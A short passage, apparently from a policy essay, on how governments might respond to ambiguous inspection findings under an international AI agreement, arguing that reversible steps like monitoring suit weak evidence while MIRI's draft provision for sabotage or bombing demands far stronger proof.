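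Some findings will stay ambiguous even after an inspection, especially if the owner had time to remove evidence. The other party could then ask for permanent monitoring of the site or reduce its own cooperation until the doubts faded. Both steps are easy to reverse if the accusation is wrong. MIRI's draft also permits sabotage and bombing as a last resort. Governments should demand far stronger evidence for those than a single alarm with a one-in-three chance of being real.
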